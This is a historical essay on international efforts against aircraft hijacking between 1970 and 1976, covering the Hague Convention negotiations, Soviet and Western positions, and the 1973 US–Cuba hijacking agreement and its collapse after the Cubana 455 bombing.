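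In the first hours, American officials did not know where all the hijacked aircraft were going. U. Alexis Johnson (1970), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, told American diplomats in Moscow to contact the Soviet foreign ministry as soon as possible and ask for help in getting the passengers, crew and aircraft released if any of the flights landed in Baghdad. None did, but the telegram shows that American officials thought Moscow had influence in Iraq and that it was worth asking the Soviets to use it for American hostages.

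On 9 September the United Nations Security Council took up the matter at the request of the United States and Britain. In Resolution 286 it called for the immediate release of all passengers and crews, and asked governments to take every possible legal step to prevent further hijackings. The Soviet Union did not use its veto.

The resolution had no visible effect on the Popular Front. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Response to Hijackings by the Popular Front*, a summary of American documents on the crisis, the embassy in Jordan reported that governments had little influence over the hijackers. The Popular Front had taken about 305 passengers and crew on the American and Swiss aircraft alone. It released about 80 women, children and old people, and demanded the release of seven Arab prisoners in Britain, Switzerland and West Germany. It then emptied the three aircraft at Dawson's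 Field and blew them up. It kept more than fifty hostages, most of them American, during the negotiations. The three European governments eventually freed all seven prisoners. The hijackings also set off open fighting between the Jordanian army and the Palestinian groups.

Nixon announced a programme against hijacking on 11 September. He put armed guards on American flights and urged all countries to accept the treaty planned for December. He described taking hostages for political ends as international blackmail, and called on countries to jointly suspend air services to any state that refused to punish or extradite hijackers who did it.

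### 1 October 1970: the ICAO council

ICAO's council met in Montreal on 18 September at the request of the United States. The American draft resolution called on ICAO's members to suspend all air services to any country that detained a hijacked aircraft, its crew or its passengers, or that failed to extradite or prosecute those responsible. On 1 October the council adopted a much weaker text. Under this text, if a member asked, the others would consult immediately about joint action, which might include suspending services. The resolution covered only hijackings for "international blackmail purposes", and it was not legally binding.

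American officials blamed France in particular. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Under Secretaries Committee (Irwin)*, a secret report to Nixon from late 1970, John Irwin wrote that the French had perhaps wanted to protect their ties with Arab and other third-world countries. Belgium and the Scandinavian countries had also been unenthusiastic. The Soviet Union had no vote because it had not yet joined.

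The resolution covered only hijackings used for blackmail, so it left out the ones that mattered most to communist governments, those by people who only wanted to escape. A country could shelter such a hijacker without facing consequences under the resolution, even if he had killed someone on the way. Two weeks later, two Soviet citizens killed someone while hijacking an aircraft to escape.

### 15 October 1970: Aeroflot Flight 244

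Pranas Brazinskas and his fifteen-year-old son Algirdas, both Lithuanians, boarded a short domestic flight at Batumi in Soviet Georgia with pistols and a grenade. A few minutes after take-off, the father handed Nadezhda Kurchenko, a nineteen-year-old flight attendant, a note ordering the pilot to fly to Turkey and stop using the radio. Kurchenko ran to warn the crew and lock the cockpit door. The pilot put the aircraft into a dive to throw the hijackers off balance, and they started shooting. They killed Kurchenko and wounded the pilot and another crew member, then forced the pilot to land at Trabzon on Turkey's Black Sea coast. According to Gilbert, it was the first successful hijacking in the Soviet Union. The father and son said the Popular Front's hijackings had given them the idea of hijacking a plane to draw attention to the Soviet occupation of Lithuania.

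The Soviet Union must have decided to join ICAO before the aircraft left Batumi, so this killing cannot have been the reason. The United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971) records that the Soviet government deposited its adherence to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, in Washington on 15 October, the day of the killing. It had already attached formal statements to the document. Membership took effect thirty days later, on 14 November.

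Flight 244 therefore cannot explain why the Soviet Union joined ICAO, or why it sent a delegation to Montreal in June. It could have made Soviet diplomats press harder for extradition over the next two months. Dawson's Field came before the deposit, so it may have sped up the decision to join, but the Soviet Union was already taking part in ICAO's work by then.

Turkey refused to extradite the two men. It was a member of NATO with a long Soviet border, and the Soviet request put it in much the same position as the American authorities in Munich in 1950, except that this time a crew member was dead. In his report to Nixon, Irwin grouped Turkey with Cuba, Algeria and North Korea as uncooperative states, because it had not completed any action against the hijackers and had held another, smaller Soviet aircraft. Yet when he considered what the United States might do to particular countries, he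 discussed Cuba, Lebanon, Egypt, Jordan, Syria and France, but not Turkey.

The two men got a colder welcome than hijackers had twenty years earlier. Scott told the University of Kansas that they were stuck in Turkey for years because governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain had begun to crack down. In 1974 a Soviet court tried them in their absence for hijacking, murder and treason, and sentenced the father to death and the son to ten years in prison. They eventually travelled through Italy and Venezuela to the United States under changed identities, with help from Lithuanian emigrants who lobbied for them.

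The United States did not send them back. It had never recognised the Soviet annexation of Lithuania, and it probably had no duty under the Hague Convention to extradite or prosecute them, because the convention came into force a year after the hijacking. The two men settled in Santa Monica, California, where the son took the name Albert Victor White. In 2002 he beat his father to death in the apartment they shared and went to prison. He wrote to Scott from prison that the hijacking had been heroic. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, had honoured Kurchenko as a heroine with a museum at the national flight academy, public parks, an asteroid named after her and a feature film. Scott considers the episode murky and thinks many defectors acted on impulse and for personal as well as political reasons.

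### November 1970: the General Assembly

On 9 November another Lithuanian, Vitautas Simokaitis, and his wife Grazina tried to divert a Soviet airliner to Sweden on a flight between Vilnius and the Baltic resort of Palanga. They failed, and a court reportedly sentenced him to death and her to three years.

By then the legal committee of the United Nations General Assembly was debating a resolution on hijacking that 34 countries had drafted. The draft urged governments to make the coming conference at The Hague a success. On 13 November, according to a United Nations report on the debate, Czechoslovakia proposed an amendment on behalf of itself and Soviet Ukraine, which had its own UN seat. The amendment would have addressed the appeal to "all" states and asked for a result "on a universal basis". Its likely purpose was to open the negotiations to communist governments outside the United Nations,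 such as East Germany's. Lebanon proposed that the Assembly ask for extradition only under whatever rules the Hague conference drew up, which would have left countries free to resist a strict rule there.

The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 25 November. The United Nations' *Aerial hijacking or interference with civil air travel* reproduces the text, in which the Assembly addressed its appeal to "States", without the Czechoslovak additions. The Assembly also asked governments to make sure that nobody used passengers, crews or aircraft "as a means of extorting advantage of any kind".

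Some delegates remembered that the United States had once been more tolerant of hijacking. At the Assembly's 1969 and 1970 sessions, Cuba's chief delegate, Ricardo Alarcón, accused the Americans of having encouraged people to hijack Cuban aircraft and ships. He said that 33 aircraft and 264 ships had been taken to the United States and other countries, and complained that the United Nations had shown no concern at the time.

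### December 1970: the bargain at The Hague

The diplomatic conference opened at The Hague on 1 December with 77 countries taking part. The organisers had not invited the Chinese government in Beijing. Irwin told Nixon in his report that he thought this made Chinese cooperation over any future hijacking even less likely.

Delegates started from the legal committee's draft, which let each country decide for itself whether to prosecute. The American and Soviet delegations both wanted something stricter. According to Poulantzas, both wished to stress that hijacking was a serious crime and not a political offence, whatever the motive. They submitted separate papers, and the Soviet delegation and its allies went furthest, asking for compulsory extradition, much as the United States had done without success in February 1969. The Soviet side's grievances were also older than the American ones, and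 the Bulgarian delegate brought up a Bulgarian aircraft that hijackers had seized in 1948.

West European governments opposed compulsory extradition. They had begun to try hijackers from the East but would not hand them over to courts that might have them shot. Fourteen delegations, including those of Britain, France, West Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries, proposed a joint text on what a country must do with a suspected hijacker, and revised it during the conference. France had fought the American plan for sanctions but co-sponsored this text, so it seems to have objected to punishing haven states, not to prosecuting hijackers.

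The other resistance came from governments that sympathised with armed movements abroad. Algeria and Tanzania voted against the revised text. Thirteen delegations abstained, among them Tunisia, Kenya, Uganda, Zambia, Chile and Indonesia. Colombia, which had been the Americans' most loyal supporter in 1969, also abstained.

The compromise, in Article 7 of the convention, was a duty to extradite hijackers or prosecute them. West European states could still grant asylum, but they would then have to prosecute. The article's phrase "without exception whatsoever" had appeared in the General Assembly's resolution a few weeks earlier. The conference also added a rule to the draft requiring each state to give its courts jurisdiction over any hijacker found in the country.

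John Rhinelander, the American legal adviser who signed for the United States, said that "this Convention deprives hijackers of asylum from prosecution." Volpe and Stewart report that the American delegation considered the final text stronger than the draft. The Soviet delegation failed to get compulsory extradition, but it did get a promise that hijackers would at least face a prosecutor, which Moscow had been unable to get from Turkey in October.

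In the final vote, 74 delegations supported the convention and none opposed it. Chile abstained because its government had just changed and its delegate had not had time to get instructions. Algeria abstained mainly because the convention took no account of the hijacker's motives. El Salvador's delegate, who was ill, said he would have voted in favour. Fifty countries signed at The Hague.

In the last week of December, a Leningrad court sentenced two of the eleven people arrested in June, Eduard Kuznetsov and Mark Dymshits, to death and gave the others severe sentences. The West Europeans now had reason to be glad that they had held out. Protests came from many countries and even from the French Communist Party. Soviet authorities replied that the trial was in line with United Nations resolutions against hijacking. This overstated the case, because the Hague Convention applies only to acts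 on board an aircraft in flight and the defendants had never left the ground. Within days the Soviet supreme court commuted both death sentences to fifteen years in labour camps.

### What the Americans expected from Moscow

Agreeing on a rule was easier than enforcing it against a friendly country. At the end of October Kissinger had asked the Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from several departments, which countries were likely to be uncooperative and what the United States could do to them, and Irwin's report was the reply.

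The committee predicted that the Soviet Union would support international enforcement in theory but would be "reluctant to bear any political or economic costs" for it. Nobody had yet tested the Soviet attitude. The committee expected the same reluctance from Britain, West Germany, Japan and other American allies.

Cuba was the obvious test. In October 1970 hijackers had taken a Costa Rican aircraft there and threatened to kill American passengers unless Costa Rica freed some prisoners. Costa Rica freed them almost at once, but Cuba kept the passengers for more than five days and the aircraft for twenty. Irwin wrote that if Cuba took no action against the hijackers, the United States would have clear grounds for using the ICAO resolution. But cutting off air services to Cuba would require the cooperation of the countries whose airlines flew there, including Spain, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet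 Union. Irwin thought the Czechoslovaks and the Soviets were unlikely to act against Cuba, "despite their hard and loud demands that hijackers should be extradited".

The committee was not much more hopeful about American pressure. Sanctions would be costly and might not change much, because governments with political motives can usually withstand a lot of economic pain. The United States had nothing left to try against North Korea, North Vietnam and China short of military action. Sanctions on Jordan or Lebanon would weaken governments that the United States was trying to support against the Palestinian groups.

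The forecast about Moscow proved correct. In 1972 ICAO's council voted 17 to 1 to call a conference on an American plan for a sanctions treaty. Egypt voted against and eight countries abstained, including the Soviet Union and France, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *U.S. Hails ICAO for Adopting Proposal to Combat Skyjacking*. The plan failed the following year.

### Détente or the hijackings

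The convention dates from the years of détente, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to reduce tensions. Nixon and Kissinger wanted better relations with Moscow and did not want lesser disputes to spoil them. One could see the agreement at The Hague as an early product of that policy, and improving relations may well have made it easier for the two delegations to back similar proposals in public.

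The dates fit the hijackings better than they fit any improvement in relations. The United States began asking for compulsory extradition months after Soviet tanks entered Prague in August 1968, when relations were bad and hijackers were taking American airliners to Cuba every few weeks. The Soviet Union began taking part in ICAO's work in June 1970, just after hijackers had taken several of its allies' aircraft to the West. The two governments moved towards the same rule that autumn even though Washington was confronting Moscow in September over a submarine base in Cuba and an invasion of Jordan by Syria, a Soviet ally.

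Détente also does not explain well what happened next. If better relations had produced the agreement, Soviet support for enforcement should have grown as relations improved. But the Soviet Union abstained on sanctions in 1972, when relations were at their best and Nixon visited Moscow to sign the first treaties limiting nuclear weapons. Soviet losses explain both Moscow's support for a duty to prosecute and its abstention on sanctions. Hijackers were taking Soviet and East European aircraft to Turkey and Western Europe, where a duty to prosecute would help Moscow. Sanctions would probably have fallen on Cuba and on Arab governments that Moscow supported.

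Hijackings may not be the only reason Soviet policy changed. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, had been flying to New York since July 1968, and a country with a growing international airline had commercial reasons to join ICAO. Those reasons would explain why the Soviet Union joined, but not why it demanded extradition.

The Soviet Union, Bulgaria and Hungary were among the first fifteen countries to join the Hague Convention, as were the United States, Israel and Jordan. But most of the hijackers the Americans wanted back were in Cuba, which refused to sign, and American officials did not expect Moscow to pressure Cuba.

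## The agreement between the United States and Cuba, 1961 to 1976

Because Cuba did not join the Hague Convention, the United States had to deal with the Cuban government if it wanted hijackers there punished. The United States had broken off diplomatic relations in January 1961, and that April Cuban exiles backed by the United States had invaded Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and been defeated. In August 1961 Cuba proposed that each country return the other's hijackers, but the United States did not pursue the idea. It made nearly the same proposal in 1968, and the two countries reached an agreement only in February 1973.

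The United States and Cuba had no diplomatic relations, so they communicated through protecting powers, which are third countries that represent one state's interests in another and carry messages between them. The State Department asked Switzerland to represent the United States in Havana in January 1961, according to diplomatic documents published by the Swiss government. Czechoslovakia represented Cuba in Washington. *Talking to the Bearded Man* (2011), a study of the Swiss mandate, describes the mandate as most demanding between 1961 and 1977, when Swiss diplomats repeatedly negotiated with Fidel Castro in person.

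### Aircraft for boats, August 1961

Cuba often did not get back the aircraft and boats that people took to Florida. A creditor of the Cuban government had obtained a court order there to seize ten of them. On 24 July 1961, Wilfredo Roman Oquendo, a Cuban-born American who supported Castro, hijacked an Eastern Air Lines Electra to Havana. He reportedly told the Cuban secret service that the Americans had taken six Cuban planes, "so here is one of theirs". Cuba held the aircraft, which was worth $3.5 million.

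On 3 August, hours after a shoot-out in El Paso, Texas, ended another attempt to reach Cuba, the Cuban government sent Washington a note through the Swiss, offering to guarantee the immunity of American boats and planes if the United States did the same for Cuban ones. In a confidential note, Cuba went further and proposed that both governments immediately send back the people responsible.

The Kennedy administration accepted the exchange of property but would not agree to return hijackers, probably because it would have had to hand over Cubans it regarded as refugees. A patrol boat that three defectors had taken to Miami returned to Cuba on 15 August, and the Electra flew back to the United States the next day. A State Department spokesman insisted that this was "definitely not a swap". As under the Tokyo Convention of two years later, the aircraft went back but the hijacker could stay.

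At two in the morning on 17 August, Che Guevara met Richard Goodwin, an adviser to Kennedy, in a suburb of Montevideo. Guevara was in Uruguay for an inter-American conference. He told Goodwin he was afraid further thefts of aircraft would be very dangerous, and suggested talks on the subject. He also wanted the two governments to use those talks to discuss larger disputes. He understood that no American president could openly negotiate with Cuba about expropriated property, the Guantánamo naval base or Cuban support for revolutionaries abroad, but that the public would accept talks about hijacking.

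Kennedy did not take up the offer. His administration instead began Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign against Castro's government, according to *El terrorismo y el acuerdo anti-secuestros en las relaciones de Cuba* by the American researcher Peter Kornbluh. Guevara's suggestion may even have made an agreement harder to reach, because it gave American officials reason to suspect that any later Cuban offer on hijacking had another purpose.

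### Mutual suspicion

Guevara also told Goodwin that Cuba was not responsible for any of the hijackings. He said that the first hijacker was "a good boy but a little wild" and was now in jail, and that the Cubans suspected the last hijacker was a CIA provocateur. A Havana radio station had said that the CIA was probably involved in an earlier hijacking, in which a Cuban guard was badly wounded.

Senator Homer Capehart said Castro was organising the hijackings of American aircraft to humiliate the United States. Representative Emanuel Celler called for a naval and air blockade, and the Los Angeles Times argued for destroying what it called a "pirate nest". Kennedy told members of Congress not to get "overexcited" when they did not have the facts.

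The suspicions had some basis. Antulio Ortiz Ramirez, who hijacked the first American airliner to Cuba on 1 May, told the pilot that he was one of Castro's secret agents and had to warn Castro of a plot to kill him. The story was false. Ramirez had gone to Cuba a few years earlier to join Castro's rebels, and the Cuban authorities had jailed him. Cuban officials could point out that the United States gave asylum to hijackers even when they had killed or wounded someone. The Cubans understandably concluded that the American government had sent the hijackers, though sheltering them does not prove that it did.

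American officials had largely dropped the charge against Cuba by the time hijackings became common. On 10 December 1968 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs published *Air piracy in the Caribbean area*, which reported that none of the testimony indicated that the Cubans had "promoted, urged, or supported the hijackings". This did not prove that Cuba was innocent, but the subcommittee had little reason to be kind to Castro, since hijackers had taken seventeen American aircraft to Cuba that year. Cuba might be willing to help stop the hijackers if it was not sending them.

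### Washington asks for what it had refused

By then Washington had approached Cuba twice through the Swiss. In July 1968 it proposed that Cubans who wanted to go home travel on the empty return flights of the refugee airlift. The United States and Cuba had set up the airlift in a memorandum signed with Swiss help on 6 November 1965. It provided for two flights a day from Varadero to Miami, and some 260,000 people left Cuba over the next seven years, according to the Swiss government. American officials hoped that letting people return legally would remove one reason for hijacking, at least psychologically, but most of the hijackers were American citizens.

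In December 1968 the United States proposed to Cuba that each country return the hijackers of commercial aircraft. Kissinger (1969) warned Nixon in *Memorandum from the President’s Assistant For National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the proposal's history might prove embarrassing. He wrote that Washington had not replied to the Cuban note of 1961 and had in effect refused "essentially the same proposal we have now made to the Cubans".

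However, the American offer covered only commercial aircraft, while Cuba's earlier offer had covered the return of people who took boats as well as aircraft. Most airliner hijackers were now heading for Cuba, and many Cubans who fled to Florida went by boat, so a reciprocal agreement on airliners alone would have helped the United States much more than Cuba.

Cuba replied on 1 February 1969 that it could not undertake to return hijackers "under present circumstances", but might act on its own if hijackings continued at the same rate. It offered to take back limited numbers of Cubans and to let passengers fly home on the hijacked aircraft if the crew, the airline and the American authorities took responsibility. Until then Cuba had made the passengers leave on a separate flight. Castro told the Swiss ambassador that the hijackings worried him, "especially since most of the hijackers are not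 completely normal people".

In the same period Cuba began quietly expelling some hijackers to third countries and encouraging others to leave, according to Kornbluh.

### Law 1226 and the American draft

On 16 September 1969 Cuba adopted Law 1226, and three days later announced it with much publicity. The law provided for the prosecution or extradition of people who hijacked aircraft or ships to Cuba. Cuba would extradite them only to countries that had a reciprocal agreement with it, and it could still give asylum to hijackers who had acted to escape death or grave repression. The law also covered people who entered or left Cuba illegally, including those who climbed the fence into the American base at Guantánamo.

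In *Memorandum From Viron P. Vaky of the National Security Council Staff*, Vaky told Kissinger that the law made few real concessions, because Cuban immigration officials would still decide who got asylum. But he thought publicity about it might discourage some hijackers. He suspected that Cuba wanted to answer foreign criticism and weaken the Organization of American States (OAS) policy of isolating it. He thought Cuba might also be testing whether the United States wanted better relations. A senior Cuban politician, Carlos Rafael Rodríguez, had just told an American newspaper that the law was an opportunity to improve them.

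Cuba also would not join the treaties that ICAO was preparing. The law's preamble rejected multilateral agreements, and in 1970 Cuba's delegate told ICAO's assembly that only bilateral agreements between equals could stop hijacking. Cuba did not want to accept terms that the United States had helped to write. In bilateral talks it could also raise exile raids from Florida, which no treaty on aircraft would cover.

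Late in 1969 the United States offered to return hijackers on a reciprocal basis, and Cuba replied that it was willing to work out an agreement based on Law 1226. In a speech on 22 April 1970 Castro said that other governments would have to accept the law without removing "a single comma". The State Department then wrote its own draft, under which each government would return hijackers of planes or ships on request but could keep its own citizens and anyone to whom it gave political asylum.

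The exception for asylum would have covered nearly every Cuban that Cuba wanted back. William Rogers, the secretary of state, had told Nixon that he expected most hijackers from Cuba to be entitled to asylum. Rogers did not expect Cuba to accept the draft, but he argued in a memorandum to Nixon that the offer would at least deny Castro a propaganda advantage and might expose Castro's "insincerity". Kissinger forwarded the memorandum with his support in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Rogers advised refusing if Castro asked the Americans to stop Cubans from leaving through Guantánamo, because stopping them would be like building a "Berlin Wall". Nixon approved the draft on 11 June 1970, and the Swiss delivered it to the Cubans in July.

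Cuba never commented on the wording of the American draft. *Memorandum from Arnold Nachmanoff of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Kissinger, describes Cuba's reply of 29 September. The Cuban foreign minister, Raúl Roa, said that Cuba would sign an agreement immediately if it covered every offence in Law 1226. The Swiss ambassador repeatedly asked him what he would change in the draft, but Roa would say only that Cuba insisted on the articles of its law and not on the preamble. The ambassador concluded that Cuba was stalling but did not want to be blamed for the delay.

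The Americans were also thinking about blame. Nachmanoff recommended sending another note to keep pressure on the Cubans, though he did not think they had become more willing to agree. By this time each government was making offers it expected the other to refuse.

The main legal obstacle was the Cuban rule against leaving without permission. At a closed Senate hearing on 20 July 1971, senators asked why the United States could not accept all of Law 1226. *Memorandum from the Assistant Legal Adviser for Inter-American Affairs (Feldman)* records the answer that the United States did not treat leaving a country without its government's consent as a crime, and considered the right to leave a human right. Feldman also noted that the Cuban law and the American draft both allowed exceptions for asylum, and that no senator had asked why this did not solve the problem. These exceptions might have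 protected individual refugees, but Washington would still have had to accept that Cubans who left without permission were criminals.

Cuba handled hijackings better than the state of the talks would suggest. According to Kornbluh, Kissinger's office described Cuba on 31 October 1970 as one of the best-behaved countries that received hijacked aircraft. Cuba released aircraft and passengers at once, often jailed the hijackers, and had recently returned one for the first time. Irwin's committee judged Cuba more harshly because of the Costa Rican airliner, but Castro was angry with Costa Rica's president and seems to have treated that aircraft as an exception.

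### The Southern Airways hijacking

The three fugitives who threatened the nuclear installation at Oak Ridge had seized a Southern Airways DC-9 with 31 passengers and crew after it left Birmingham, Alabama, on 10 November 1972. They demanded ten million dollars, and made the threat when the airline gave them only two million. They shot and wounded the copilot before flying to Havana, where the Cuban authorities arrested them and returned the ransom to the airline.

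These men had come to Cuba because it had no working extradition arrangement with the United States, not because of its politics. In an interview in *Stolen flights. “Hands up” again? (II)* (Hernández, 2022), Charlie Hill, an American militant who has lived in Cuba since 1971, made the same distinction. He called the Southern Airways hijackers common criminals and said that the United States agreed to a deal after their case. Cuba could present a Black Power activist who hijacked an aircraft as a victim of American repression, but it gained nothing from sheltering men who had shot a pilot for money. It was also trying to restore relations with its Latin American neighbours, which were losing aircraft to hijackers too.

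A few days later Radio Havana announced that Cuba was ready to take steps towards a broad agreement if the United States showed the same interest. The Cuban government said it did not want the country to be a refuge for people responsible for criminal acts. Rogers asked the Swiss to pass on an American offer to negotiate. Hurwitch's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary Rogers and Swiss Ambassador Schnyder* records that Rogers separated hijacking from the rest of American policy towards Cuba, which would not change. Rogers also accepted Castro's wish to negotiate through the Swiss rather than directly.

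On 25 November Cuban officials in Havana gave the Swiss a draft agreement. It proposed prison sentences of ten to thirty years for hijackers and required each government to punish people who used its territory to prepare attacks on aircraft or ships. Within a week American officials had written a counter-proposal that followed the Cuban text as closely as they thought possible.

Accounts of the American changes differ. Kornbluh writes that the Americans wanted to seriously consider extradition, exclude past cases, stiffen the penalties and require the return of ransom money. Hernández (2022), in *Stolen flights. “Hands up” again? (I)*, cites Kornbluh but describes almost the reverse, with the Americans resisting extradition, tougher penalties and the return of property. Kornbluh is probably right about extradition and ransom money, because the final agreement provides for both. The evidence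 favours Hernández on penalties, because in December the Swiss ambassador, Silvio Masnata, had to assure the Cubans that the United States considered these crimes serious even though the American text set no minimum sentence.

Meyer sent Rogers the Swiss report of that conversation, held on 20 December, in *Information Memorandum from Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs (Meyer)*. Masnata found the Cuban deputy foreign minister relaxed and courteous. Cuban lawyers were still studying the American text, but he said the differences did not seem insurmountable. Masnata told him that the United States would not ask Cuba to change its own laws, and noticed that this caught his attention. The assurance was important because the Cuban government had insisted on its own law in every detail.

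Both sides made concessions to reach the agreement. *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff* (1973) attributes the failure of earlier talks to Cuba's demands for a ban on piracy by exile groups and for the return of exiles who had left illegally, including those already in the United States. Cuba now dropped its demand for the return of people who had already left. The United States agreed to include boats in the agreement and promised to prosecute exiles who attacked Cuba from American soil.

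### What the memorandum required

The agreement consisted of four notes exchanged on 15 February 1973, rather than a single document signed by both governments, and it took effect at once. In Washington, Rogers sent the Czechoslovak chargé d'affaires a note that quoted the memorandum in full and accepted it, and the chargé accepted it for Cuba. In Havana, Roa exchanged similar notes with Masnata, the Swiss ambassador, who accepted for the United States. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974) contains the full text. Czechoslovakia helped conclude the agreement even though the United States had refused to return hijackers to it twenty years earlier.

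Under article one, anyone who "seizes, removes, appropriates or diverts" an aircraft or vessel registered in one country and brings it to the other commits an offence. The country of arrival must either return that person for trial or try him in its own courts. If it tries him, it must do so for the offence with the most severe penalty that fits the circumstances, so it could not charge an armed hijacker only with illegal entry.

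This is stricter than the Hague Convention, under which a state only has to submit the case to its prosecutors. It is also broader, because it does not require force or threats, so it would have covered the Cuban captain who flew his own passengers to Miami in 1958. But the memorandum covered only future acts. It also applied only to aircraft and vessels from one of the two countries that ended up in the other, so Cuba had no obligation to the United States under it if someone hijacked a Colombian airliner to Havana.

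The country of arrival could either return a person or put him on trial, so Washington never had to send anyone back to Cuba as long as it was willing to try him. If the country of arrival had no law against what the person had done, it had to return him unless the offence was minor.

Article one also required the country of arrival to protect the passengers, crew and aircraft and help them continue their journey without delay. The country also had to protect and send on "any funds obtained by extortion", a provision that the Southern Airways ransom had made necessary.

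Article two required each government to try, "with a view to severe punishment", anyone who used its territory to organise or join an expedition that attacked aircraft or vessels travelling to or from the other country, or that carried out similar attacks inside it. In practice this mainly affected the United States, because militant Cuban exiles had their bases in Florida. The article was the Cuban government's most valuable gain from the agreement. It required Washington to prosecute people who had used American territory to organise attacks, but did not make it responsible for every exile attack.

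Article three required each country to strictly apply its own immigration, health and customs laws to citizens of the other who arrived in violation of them. This seems to be what remained of Cuba's demand that the United States treat illegal departure as a crime. But the article concerned illegal entry, and each country applied its own law, so the United States could still admit Cubans who had left without permission.

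Under article four, a government could take mitigating circumstances into account if the hijacker was wanted for strictly political reasons and was in "real and imminent danger of death without a viable alternative" for leaving. This did not apply if he had extorted money or physically injured anyone during the hijacking.

These conditions would have excluded the hijackers who killed a guard on a Cuban airliner and still received asylum in the United States. They would also have excluded someone who faced a long prison sentence, but not death, for his politics. The article is vague about what a government could do for a person who met the conditions. Vallimarescu told his superior that it left asylum possible, but the text refers only to extenuating or mitigating circumstances, which could mean just a lighter sentence. The ambiguity probably helped, because American officials could say that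 they had protected asylum and Cuban officials could say that hijackers would be punished.

The agreement would last five years, and the two governments could renew it for another five by express decision. Either could end it earlier with six months' written notice. It included no procedure for settling disputes, so a government that thought the other was breaking the agreement could only complain or end the agreement.

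### Nixon's condition

Nixon disliked Castro intensely and did not want the agreement to look like the start of better relations. According to Kornbluh, he also did not want to anger Cuban exiles in the United States. On 13 February 1973 Rogers went through the terms with him. The log of one recorded telephone call that day, the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 43-66* (1973), lists extradition, Southern Airways and normalisation among the topics. Nixon asked whether the memorandum touched on normal relations, because "that's the only thing that would concern me". Rogers assured him that it did not change policy towards Cuba, and told reporters the same two days later.

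Rogers also assured foreign governments that the United States still firmly supported the OAS sanctions against Cuba and would not change its policy without consulting them. *Circular telegram 43380 From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Posts* carried his message to sixteen American ambassadors in Latin America and the Caribbean, who were to deliver it to foreign ministers. The governments were grateful, but their reactions suggested that support for the sanctions was weakening. Four Caribbean states, including Barbados and Guyana, had recently opened relations with Cuba.

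Nixon could accept the agreement because it kept hijacking separate from all other issues. For the same reason, Cuba got none of the wider talks that Guevara had hoped for in 1961. Relations later warmed somewhat, as the two governments held secret talks in 1974 and the Ford administration allowed foreign subsidiaries of American companies to trade with Cuba. The historian Teishan Latner writes on OUPblog that hijackings to Cuba fell sharply after the agreement, but that hijacking did not itself cause the thaw of the later 1970s.

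### Boats and machine guns

The first serious disputes were about boats. In early April 1976, attackers with machine guns fired on two Cuban fishing boats between Cuba and Florida, killing one fisherman and wounding three. Callers told Miami radio stations that an exile group, the Cuban National Liberation Front, was responsible. Castro called the attack "a flagrant violation of the agreement", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Threat to U.S.-Cuba agreement*. He threatened to end it if such attacks continued and the attackers went unpunished. The United States had already rejected Cuba's charge that American threats had inspired the attack, as the Miami News' *U.S. tells Castro boat attack not ours* (1976) reported.

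Castro had a stronger case for demanding action than for claiming that the United States had breached the agreement. Article two required the United States to make a serious effort to prosecute exiles who attacked a Cuban boat if they had prepared the attack in Florida, and Cuba could reasonably ask what that effort was. The article did not require the United States to guarantee that exiles would never attack.

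In August Cuba complained about four cases in which Cubans had stolen boats to reach the United States. It warned that if the United States did not punish them, it might treat this as an American withdrawal from the agreement. The State Department replied in its *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana* that two of the boats had never entered American waters and were presumably lost at sea. The United States offered to return the other two, both small dinghies, but would not punish the people who had taken them, and pointed out that nobody had used firearms or threatened anyone.

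The American position was sound on the two lost boats, since article one applied only to vessels that someone brought to the other country. It was weaker on the dinghies, because article one covered anyone who took a registered vessel across and did not mention firearms or threats. The United States could have argued that the dinghies were not registered vessels, but it did not do so in its reply. American officials were in effect applying the agreement to violent hijackings and treating a stolen dinghy as an escape, much as they had before 1973.

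### Cubana Flight 455

On 6 October 1976 a bomb destroyed a Cubana airliner off the coast of Barbados, killing all 73 people on board. Louise Martin, reporting from Havana that month, listed the dead as 11 Guyanese, 5 North Koreans and 57 Cubans, including Cuba's fencing team. Castro told mourners that rescuers had recovered the remains of only eight of the Cubans, according to the text in *Conquistar la justicia* (Aragon 2006).

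Kornbluh writes that anti-Castro exiles operating from Caracas had arranged the bombing. FBI and CIA documents identified Orlando Bosch and Luis Posada Carriles, a former CIA operative, as the men behind it. According to a source in a secret CIA report, Posada said days before the attack that his group was going to hit a Cuban airliner and that Bosch had the details. One of the men who planted the bomb had an FBI attaché's name and telephone number in his notebook.

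On 15 October Castro spoke to a crowd of more than a million in Havana. He accused the CIA of taking a direct part in the bombing and announced that Cuba was ending the 1973 agreement. A Cuban note reached the State Department through the Swiss that evening. Castro was ending the agreement under its own terms, which required six months' notice, so it remained in effect until 15 April 1977.

In a second *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*, the State Department called the decision "unjustified and arbitrary". It stated categorically that the United States had nothing to do with the bombing and that the CIA had no prior knowledge of the attacks Castro had listed. It also denied Castro's claim that it had ignored his earlier warning, citing the exchange of notes in August. It said the American government would hold Cuba "strictly accountable" for any encouragement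 the decision gave to hijackers.

The denial of involvement is more credible than the suggestion that American agencies knew nothing. The CIA report about Posada that Kornbluh describes shows that the agency had received at least some information about a plan to attack an airliner. Hernández, a Cuban political scientist with no sympathy for American policy, also concludes that the CIA did not plan the bombing, but writes that the FBI had indications that exiles were preparing it. Castro had more evidence for suspecting American involvement in 1976 than Cuban officials had in 1961, but his charge went beyond that evidence.

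It is also doubtful that the United States broke the agreement by failing to stop the bombing. Kornbluh suggests that article two could be read as requiring the United States to punish Posada and Bosch severely when they later lived in Miami. But article two covered people who organised attacks within American territory, and by Kornbluh's own account these men worked from Caracas. Cuba's strongest complaint was that Washington had tolerated armed exile groups for years, although the agreement was supposed to end that tolerance. Once Castro believed the agreement had failed to do so, he had little reason to keep a promise that mainly protected American airliners.

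Even then, Cuba did not cut off diplomatic contact. Roa accepted the American reply and remarked that it showed a slightly different attitude from Kissinger's earlier statements about the crash. An American official thought Roa might be hinting to the next administration that Cuba wanted to talk.

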